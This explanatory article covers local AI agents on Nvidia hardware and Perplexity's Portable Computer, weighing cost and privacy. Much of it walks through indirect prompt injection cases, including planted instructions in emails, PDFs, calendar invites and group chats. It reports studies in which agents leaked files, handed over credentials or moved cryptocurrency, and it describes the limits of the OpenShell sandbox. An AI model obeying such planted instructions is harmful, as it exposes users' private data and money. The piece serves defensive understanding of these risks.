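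Local use consumes no credits, as Nvidia says, but it still uses electricity. At Morishige's speed for one user, generating a million tokens with Lightning on a DGX Spark costs about 15 cents in electricity. With eight simultaneous requests, that falls to about 4 cents. Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 5090 costs about 22 cents per million tokens at Nvidia's 131 tokens per second, counting only the card and assuming it draws maximum power. Someone who already owns the card for gaming can ignore its purchase price, but may still save little or nothing compared with renting a similar open model.

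Local AI looks much cheaper when compared with a frontier model than with a smaller cloud model. In LangChain's test, replacing Opus with Lightning, still running in the cloud, cut the bill from $11.45 to $0.72. Moving Lightning to the user's own machine could save at most that $0.72. About 94% of the possible saving therefore came from choosing a smaller model, which doesn't require buying any hardware.

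## What local agents protect, and what they expose

Running an agent at home saves few people money, so privacy is the stronger reason to do it. An agent that works all day on someone's email, files and messages handles most of what they write and receive. If its model runs in the cloud, the provider receives that material too. Nvidia therefore recommends Muse Glimmer for reading private documents and messages, and for "credential handling", which means using access keys and login tokens while the model stays on the device.

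Running the model locally keeps this material from the model's provider, but it doesn't determine what the agent sends out through its tools or what the agent has permission to do.

### What Portable Computer does locally

Perplexity's Portable Computer installs everything a local agent needs in one package: a model, the software that runs it, an agent program with tools, connectors to other services, and a sandbox that separates the agent from the rest of the machine. Nuñez (2026), in *Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer*, describes a demonstration on a DGX Spark in which a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model read a fictional investor's tax forms and investment documents. The model pointed out unnecessary fees, and the app's counter for cloud credits stayed at zero throughout the task.

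Perplexity designed the agent program for a small model. Qwen3.8-27B accepts about 260,000 tokens, but Perplexity found that its performance begins to suffer beyond 100,000. The program therefore gives the model short instructions and a few core tools, and loads other abilities only when a task needs them. TechSpot reports that on Perplexity's own set of 53 office tasks, the program scored 82.6% on a DGX Spark, while two other agent programs, Pi and Hermes, scored 77.6% and 74.0%.

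Nuñez reports that the app also ran on Linux PCs with a 24 GB Nvidia card at launch, although Nvidia listed support for RTX cards as "coming soon". In its article on Portable Computer, HotHardware warns that a 24 GB card leaves little room for a long context. Based on the cache sizes given earlier, a four-bit Qwen3.8-27B would have room for roughly 80,000 tokens, not far below the length at which its performance starts to suffer anyway.

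### What leaves the machine

In a second demonstration, the agent analysed a file of customer data locally and then posted the result to a Slack channel. All the computing took place on the user's machine, but the analysis still ended up on Slack's servers. Other typical requests also send something out:

| Request | Where the model runs | What leaves the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Review a folder of tax forms | DGX Spark | Nothing, if the agent uses only local tools |
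| Summarise recent Gmail messages | DGX Spark | Requests to Gmail, which already has the messages |
| Post an analysis to Slack | DGX Spark | The finished analysis |
| Fix a bug and update the project on GitHub | DGX Spark | The changed code |
| Look something up on the web | DGX Spark | The search terms |
| Hand a difficult step to a cloud model | Perplexity's cloud service | The step and the material it needs |

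Portable Computer asks for permission before it sends a step to the cloud. Tom's Guide's *Perplexity’s new local-first AI runs on your PC* describes this as essential, because a local agent that quietly switched to the cloud for hard tasks would be much less private. Files can stay on the device, but the cloud model still needs enough information to do the step. To judge whether an investment fee is too high, for instance, it would need at least the fee and some details of the investment.

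Connected services also keep their own records, as UC San Diego's *TritonAI Harness Privacy Statement* notes about the university's agent. The university calls this agent "local-first" because project files and task history stay on the user's computer. But the agent sends selected material to a model through a campus gateway, so a "local-first" agent doesn't always use a local model.

In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Google researchers Chung and Badhe (2026) accept that local processing reduces routine data transfers, but write that it "answers only where computation occurs". An assistant can still combine facts from a calendar, emails and drafts, and later put them in a message to the wrong person. It may also keep summaries and search indexes that another user of the computer, an administrator or malware could read. Chung and Badhe examined systems from Apple, Google and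 Microsoft, but not Portable Computer, and found that public documents described only broad limits on the data each system could use.

### Why prompt injection works wherever the model runs

A language model receives the user's instructions, the files it reads and the results of its tools as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches it to follow the user and treat the rest as information, but nothing guarantees that it will. An attacker can put instructions in an email, web page or document and wait for an agent to read them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

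*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a user who asks OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent behind the PinchBench test, to summarise recent Slack conversations and write a to-do list. The agent gathers messages, web pages and local documents into one context, and any of them could contain an instruction that an attacker planted without touching the computer. If the agent can also read private files and send messages, the instruction could make it pass those files on.

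Moving the model to a DGX Spark doesn't remove this risk, because the agent reads the same emails and has the same tools. The agent may be able to do more damage if it gains access to the whole computer. In February, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, compared agents like OpenClaw to malware for this reason and argued that Perplexity's cloud agent was safer, according to Fortune (2026).

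Six months later, Perplexity launched a local agent of its own. Its sandbox addresses much of Srinivas's objection, which was mainly about broad access to files, passwords and settings. If the sandbox isn't available, the agent program shuts down instead of running tools without it. Tom's Guide still wanted more detail about what the agent can access and how users control its permissions.

Permissions matter even without an attacker. Lightning requested the same weather report 159 times, which was harmless, but sending the same message 159 times would not be.

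### How often small open models resist

In tests from 2026, the success rate of prompt injection varied widely with the model and the attack. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, gave 19 models realistic command-line jobs and planted instructions in file contents, file names, program output and other places. Some of these instructions told the agent to leak keys or create an administrator account. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tests a simpler case, in which a model writes compliance documents from material containing planted instructions. The table also includes Meta's figures for Muse Glimmer, given earlier.

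| Test | Successful attacks on small open models | Successful attacks on cloud models |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B 13.8%, Gemma-3-12B 18.7% | Claude Haiku 4.5 8.4% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Qwen2.5-7B 89.7%, Llama-3.1-8B 85.5%, Mistral-7B 83.8% | GPT-4o 55.8%, Claude Sonnet 5 10.7% |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer 28%, Qwen3.6-27B 40% | – |

The rows aren't comparable with one another because each test used different attacks. In the first two rows, the small models did worse than the cloud models, but those small models are older than the ones Nvidia promoted in August. Meta's figures are the closest guide to the August models.

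Size alone doesn't explain the differences. Nguyen and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's general knowledge and its resistance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a large public competition, attributes resistance more to a model's family and training than to its ability. Training a small model for resistance could therefore make it much more resistant.

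Large open models come closer to the best cloud models in resisting attacks. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), standard attacks succeeded on the first try at most 2.2% of the time against recent models of both kinds. Subtler attacks, which aim for a wrong result close to what the user asked for, succeeded 16.4% of the time against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 13.7% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% against Claude Opus 5.

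An attacker can try repeatedly against an agent that reads incoming messages all day. Attacks on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded 16.4% of the time with one try and 32.2% with three. If the attempts had been independent, the three-try rate would have been about 42%, so some tasks evidently resist repeated attacks better than others.

Attackers can also revise an instruction after seeing it fail. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the original attacks on seven web-browsing agents succeeded in at most 4% of tasks. With up to 64 attempts, the rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and at least 79% against the other five. Attacks that had to make the agent change something, rather than just give a false answer, succeeded less often, with rates of 8% against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5. In *IterInject* (2026), revised attacks succeeded in 162 of 248 cases against Qwen3.5-27B, an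 earlier relative of the model in Portable Computer.

An attacker can also download the same open model that an agent uses and practise attacks on it unnoticed. Switching to a strong cloud model may therefore make the agent harder to hijack, but it sends the provider the data the user wanted to keep on their own computer.

### Attacks on working agents

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with working Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and Telegram accounts, local files and a small cryptocurrency wallet. They report that between 10.7% and 29.6% of 169 attacks succeeded, depending on which of five large models the agent used. The attackers' goals included stealing protected information and transferring cryptocurrency.

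All 15 attacks through a group chat succeeded against all five models. They account for most of the roughly 18 successful attacks on the most resistant model. Outside group chats, success rates ranged from about 2% to 23%. OpenClaw accepted instructions from people in the chat without checking whether they had authority over it. Changing the model wouldn't reliably fix that, but the agent program could be changed to accept commands only from its owner.

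Whether an attack obtains keys also depends on the model. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), none of 14 attempts to obtain credentials succeeded with GPT-5.4 mini, while 4 of 14 did with the open model Kimi K2.5. Fourteen attempts per model are too few to give precise rates. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) reports that OpenClaw blocked an average of 61% of attempts to steal credentials or data, its best result for any type of attack. Checks for access to login keys and for outgoing data contributed to this result.

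Perplexity has had a related problem with Comet, its browser agent. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* shows how a calendar invitation could make Comet leak files from a user's PC. Once the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent searched folders and opened and read sensitive files without any further action from the user. A sandbox that kept Comet out of those folders would have blocked the attack.

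These are all researchers' tests and demonstrations, so they show what an attacker could do but not how often users of local agents have lost data.

### What NemoClaw and OpenShell restrict

Nvidia adds safeguards to local processing. *NVIDIA Brings Local AI Agents To Its Most Powerful Workstation PC* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes NemoClaw, the company's open blueprint for building an agent from a model, an agent program and a secure runtime. The runtime, OpenShell, puts the agent in a sandbox and enforces rules the user sets. In June, Nvidia announced that NemoClaw would cover all its local AI hardware, from GeForce RTX PCs to the DGX Station.

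OpenShell's rules apply even if an attacker has taken control of the model's behaviour, because separate software enforces them. Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes both the restrictions and their weaknesses:

| Area | What OpenShell does by default | Limit that Nvidia admits |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Blocks every outside address that isn't on the user's list | The agent can send private data to any address on the list |
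| Requests to listed addresses | Checks the address and the program, but not the content | With content checks on, it only logs forbidden requests unless the user tells it to block them |
| Files | Lets the agent write in its working folders, read system folders and open nothing else | On Linux versions without the necessary feature, the sandbox runs without these limits |
| Credentials | Adds the cloud model's access key outside the sandbox, so the agent never receives it | An agent with a stolen key can bypass this if the user has listed the provider's address |

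OpenShell also runs the agent without administrator rights and blocks system functions that could help it escape from the sandbox.

Suppose a PDF in the investor's folder contains a planted instruction to send the computer's login keys to a stranger's server. OpenShell would block this in two ways, because the keys are outside the agent's folders and the server isn't on the list of allowed servers. But if the instruction is to post the tax forms in a shared Slack channel, and the user has given the agent access to both, the default settings would allow it. Stricter rules could make Slack read-only, but then the agent couldn't post the analysis the user wanted.

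The same trade-off applies to access keys. In its August post, Nvidia recommends Muse Glimmer for work with keys and tokens because the model stays on the device. OpenShell keeps the cloud provider's key away from the agent, which is safer because a planted instruction can't make the agent reveal a key it doesn't have.

OpenShell prompts the user when the agent tries to reach a new address. An agent working overnight has to wait for an answer or work without access. Any address the user approves, even carelessly, stays approved until they delete and recreate the sandbox.

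Zhao and colleagues' results support this kind of control over an agent's actions. They combined a filter for suspicious text with a check on each tool call before it ran. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this stopped every attack in their test that would otherwise have succeeded, and it interrupted only 1% of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. But they tailored the defence to their own attacks, and they warn against treating the result as a general safety claim.

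Warnings in the agent's instructions can also help. Nguyen and colleagues found that they cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of attacks that worked unusually often. Separate models meant to detect harmful text lowered it only to about 44%.

On 1 December, Delgado announced that Portable Computer's Windows app would offer OpenShell as a beta later that week. Delgado describes a developer who lets an agent edit and test freely in one project while the rest of the computer stays off limits. OpenShell would give Perplexity's users a documented set of rules in addition to the app's own sandbox. But the file restrictions in Nvidia's guide depend on a Linux feature, while the Windows version of OpenShell uses Microsoft's security functions, so Windows users can't assume that the same defaults and weaknesses apply.
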